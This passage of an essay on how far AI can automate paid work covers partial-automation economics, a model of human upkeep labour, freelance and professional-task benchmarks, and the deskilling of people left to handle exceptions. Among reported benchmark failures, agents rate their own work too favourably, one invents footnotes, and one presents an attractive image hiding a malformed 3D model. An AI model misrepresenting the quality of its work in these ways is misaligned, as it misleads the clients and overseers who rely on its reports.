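The insurer spends the least by leaving 3.4% of its claims, or 3,400 a year, to people. If a thousand such insurers shared one system and split the cost of training it, that share would fall to about 0.34%, or about 340 claims a year at each insurer. The calculation also assumes that the insurer can recognize which claims to give to people.

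Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, using 420 tasks from 263 American occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about how accurately each task must be done. If every firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for these vision tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. If firms share systems across the whole economy, that share rises sharply, and firms that adopt a system typically automate the large majority of the task.

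According to the paper, partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. This conclusion depends on whether the cost of accuracy keeps rising as steeply as it does now, and a learning algorithm that needed far fewer examples would change it. The estimates come only from computer vision, although Li and colleagues expect the same mechanism in language models.

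A second model gives people a permanent role for a different reason, which is that the work keeps changing. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, divide workers into two groups. One produces ordinary goods and services. The other keeps AI systems dependable by grading their output, auditing them, handling exceptions and updating the examples. This second group builds up a stock of AI capability, $k$, which loses a fraction $\delta$ of its value in each period as standards, products and customers change:

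$$k_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,k_t + \eta L_S$$

Here $L_S$ is the amount of labour in the second group and $\eta$ is how much capability each unit of it produces. Once the economy settles down, the share of all labour in that group is

$$s = \frac{\gamma\delta}{\gamma\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of ordinary production, and $\gamma$ is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, labour's share is two-thirds, $r$ is 5% and a fifth of the capability goes out of date each year, $s$ is 5.7%. Ansari and colleagues estimate 5–7% from their own calibration. The share is above zero whenever $\delta$ is, however good the AI becomes.

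That result follows almost directly from the assumption in the equation for $k$ that only human labour can restore capability, which means people must always do the upkeep. If an AI system could read a new court ruling, write the examples and retrain itself, the equation would need another term and the share could fall to zero. The pace at which work changes also has little effect on the result. With the same figures, if all the capability went out of date every year, the upkeep would still take only 6.7% of labour. So if AI could eventually produce the ordinary goods and services as well, over 90% of workers would have to find something else to do, even under assumptions that guarantee people a role.

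### What goes wrong in tests on paid work?

If unfamiliar cases are the main obstacle to automation, AI should do well on typical work and fail mostly on unusual cases. Three large tests are relevant to this prediction, although none sorted its tasks by how unusual they were.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, most of them for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work was judged acceptable.

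The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, although The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects, so the true figure could have been as low as 14.6%. In late October, the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

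Most of the failures in the original study had little to do with novelty. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Typical failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one drawing to the next. A shortage of data may still explain some of these failures, since models have probably seen few recordings of people using 3D design software. But many people use that software every day, so companies could record them.

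Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. They also judged their own work too favourably, and an agent won't refer a fault to anyone if it doesn't detect it. Results improved when a second agent criticised each draft, but an automated judge still passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed only 6.25%. In one of them, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

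AI scores much higher on OpenAI's test, GDPval. Professionals from dozens of occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, and other professionals compared the AI's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Its 1,320 tasks take an expert about seven hours each on average. GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), yet AI's effects on the economy were still small.

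One reason may be that the tasks leave out parts of real jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole profession. The person who sets a GDPval task has already found the relevant files and decided what the client needs, which may be the hard part of judgement-heavy work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team.

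The Epoch essay describes a more informal test, in which its writer tried to hand over parts of his own job. One was the completely familiar task of copying a finished article, with its footnotes, from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. Claude couldn't copy the text properly, and ChatGPT's agent copied it but made up the footnotes. These agents of early 2026 failed because they were bad at operating a web browser, not because the task was new.

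The largest of the three tests comes from MIT's FutureTech group. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 17,000 evaluations of AI work on over 3,000 text-based tasks from an American government database of occupations. Workers with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits.

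On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The rate across all models and tasks was about 60%, and ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. It falls surprisingly little as tasks get longer, from 60% to about 52% when a task is ten times as long.

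Mertens and colleagues used only examples that the workers considered realistic and representative of the job. They would probably have excluded the aquarium claim, so their results can't show how AI handles such cases. They did find that the models of 2024 and 2025 often failed on ordinary ones.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, though they regard this as a fast scenario. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, reducing it from 35% to 1% would take 12 to 16 years, until roughly 2038 to 2042. Jobs where a 10% failure rate is acceptable could therefore be automated long before jobs where the limit is 1%.

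### Will the remaining work shrink to nothing?

Patel expects the office jobs that survive for now to be the ones that regularly involve unfamiliar problems. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that companies can train AI for the common tasks of an accountant or an analyst because they are common, and that AI companies' growing revenue shows how valuable this is. He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, bring problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, mainly because AI makes them more productive.

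He could win that bet even if he were wrong about unfamiliar problems. Suppose AI cuts the human work in each software project by 80%, and software becomes so cheap that companies order six times as many projects. Demand for engineers would then rise by 20%, even if all their remaining work were routine. To test his explanation, someone would have to look at how engineers spend their time in 2028.

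Patel's forecast is also only a version of the weak conclusion. He says AI companies plan to overcome the shortage of examples by automating AI research first, as Forethought expects, but he leaves open whether that will work.

The opposing view is that the work left to people will keep shrinking until none remains. The Epoch essay predicts this for its writer's own job, though not soon. As AI learns some parts of the job, he expects to spend more time on the parts it can't yet do. For instance, if it learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. He thinks this can go on for surprisingly long, because people often don't know what else a job requires until the obvious parts are automated. But he expects AI to learn the last of these parts too, a handful of years after 2029.

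Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would need such general skills that it could probably do most new jobs as well. The electronic calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do their next jobs, because it had no other skills. The argument is a serious challenge to the expectation that people will keep moving on to new work, though an AI that completes a fifth of freelance projects is still far from being able to do all remote work.

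An occupation can also disappear while some of its tasks remain. The office with 60 handlers needed only ten once the system took over most claims. If the remaining work then halved every few years, after four halvings it would fill a little over half of one full-time job. The insurer would probably give that work to a lawyer or a manager. The share of claims that the system gets wrong could keep falling even if new kinds of claim never stopped arriving.

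### When people see only the exceptions

People kept on to handle the exceptions may lose the skill to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem among operators of factories, power stations and other automated plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operators to take over when something unusual happens. But operators keep their skills by using them, and automation takes away most of their practice. A more reliable system therefore leaves them less prepared for its failures, when the job is hardest.

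Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of operators had learned by running the plant by hand, so early automation relied on skills that later operators would not acquire. A claims office could have the same problem. Its senior handlers can make sense of a claim involving a plumbed-in aquarium partly because they have settled thousands of burst-pipe claims. A trainee who joins after the system has taken over the burst-pipe claims will never get that experience.

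In the referral example, handlers were right on 85% of the new claims. If lack of practice lowered their accuracy to 60%, the same as the system's, total errors would rise from 157 to 217, the number the system made on its own. The insurer would then be paying for 640 hours of work that prevented no errors, and would have good reason to let the system decide every claim. The job could therefore be fully automated without the AI getting any better at unusual claims.

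An insurer could guard against this by having its handlers decide a random sample of routine claims without seeing the system's answers. That would keep the handlers in practice, and comparing their answers with the system's would help the insurer find mistakes the system made on claims it had not referred to them.
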